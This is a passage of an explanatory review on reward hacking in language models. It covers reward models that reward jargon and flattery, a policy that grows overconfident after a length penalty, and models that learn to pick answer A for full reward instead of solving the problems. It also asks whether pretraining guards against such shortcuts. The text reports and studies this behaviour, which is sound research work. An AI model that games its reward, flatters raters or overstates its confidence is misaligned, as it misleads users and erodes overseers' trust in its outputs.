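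The policy also causes the shift that exposes the reward model's mistake. People chose between answers written before this training, in which jargon may have been a fair sign of quality. As the policy learns to add jargon whether or not it improves the answer, the reward model has to score more and more answers in which jargon is a poor sign of quality. A reward model can even make the right choices for the wrong reasons, and *R-Align* (2026) found that policies trained on such reward models deteriorated.

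Sometimes the raters themselves favour agreement, so a reward model that favours it has predicted their choices correctly, and the fault lies in those choices rather than in misgeneralisation. Shapira's team think this is the main source of sycophancy. The results of Bharadwaj's team are consistent with that, since their reward models favoured flattering answers about as often as people did. For jargon and vagueness, however, the reward models departed from people's choices. One training pipeline can therefore have faulty human choices for one feature and a reward model that misgeneralises for another.

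Penalizing one shortcut can lead a model to another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on a reward model's scores and subtracted points for every 100 tokens. The answers became shorter, but the model also expressed too much confidence and got fewer open-ended factual questions right. Neither the overconfidence nor the drop in accuracy occurred without the length penalty. Lamparth's team conclude that the model began expressing more confidence as another way to raise its score. Shorter answers might also have increased confidence more directly, by leaving less room for doubts and qualifications.

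They also prove that scoring a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers cannot show whether the correction removed a bias or moved it, even if the tester knows the true reward. The tester has to examine the answers that a policy produces after training on the corrected scores. Testing a CoinRun agent on more levels from the generator used in its training has the same problem.

### Does pretraining help?

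Pretraining might protect a model from learning shortcuts, because the model has already learned a great deal about arithmetic, facts and what people usually mean. It may then need only a small adjustment to learn the intended rule, whereas the CoinRun agent had to learn what a coin was. But during pretraining the model also learns which words, formats and opinions tend to go together, and any of these links could become a shortcut.

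Some results favour the optimistic view. The larger Qwen models that Mishra's team trained, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, mostly kept solving the problems even though choosing A would have earned full reward. A model that can already solve nearly every problem earns its reward that way from the start, so there is little pressure to change. In Song's experiment, training on unanswerable mathematics problems also taught the three larger models to admit ignorance about facts, as if they already had some general notion of a question without an answer. However, the answerable questions in the tests were all mathematical, so a model that had become too ready to say "I don't know" about facts would have scored just as well.

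Size alone does not protect a model from learning this shortcut. Llama 3.1-8B is larger than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, but it still learned to choose A. The two model families also differ in their pretraining data, and Mishra's team did not vary size and pretraining data separately.

The swapped tags are the clearest evidence on the other side. In separate training runs, a web index number and a notebook header were equally reliable signs of a factual question, but only the web index number triggered many needless searches. Nothing in the 1,000 training questions explains why the model would link the index number more strongly to searching. The model most likely learned that association in pretraining, which made one arbitrary tag a much stronger shortcut than the other.

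Pretraining affects reward models too. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Llama and on Gemma, Google's open model, differed systematically in the values they scored highly. The differences matched those between the underlying language models, and they persisted when the researchers trained new reward models on the same source and amount of preference data. These results show that human choices do not fully determine what a reward model rewards, although a value that comes from pretraining is not necessarily a shortcut.

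Both views can be right, because pretraining can make both the intended concept and the spurious feature more available. Which one gains more will probably depend on the task.
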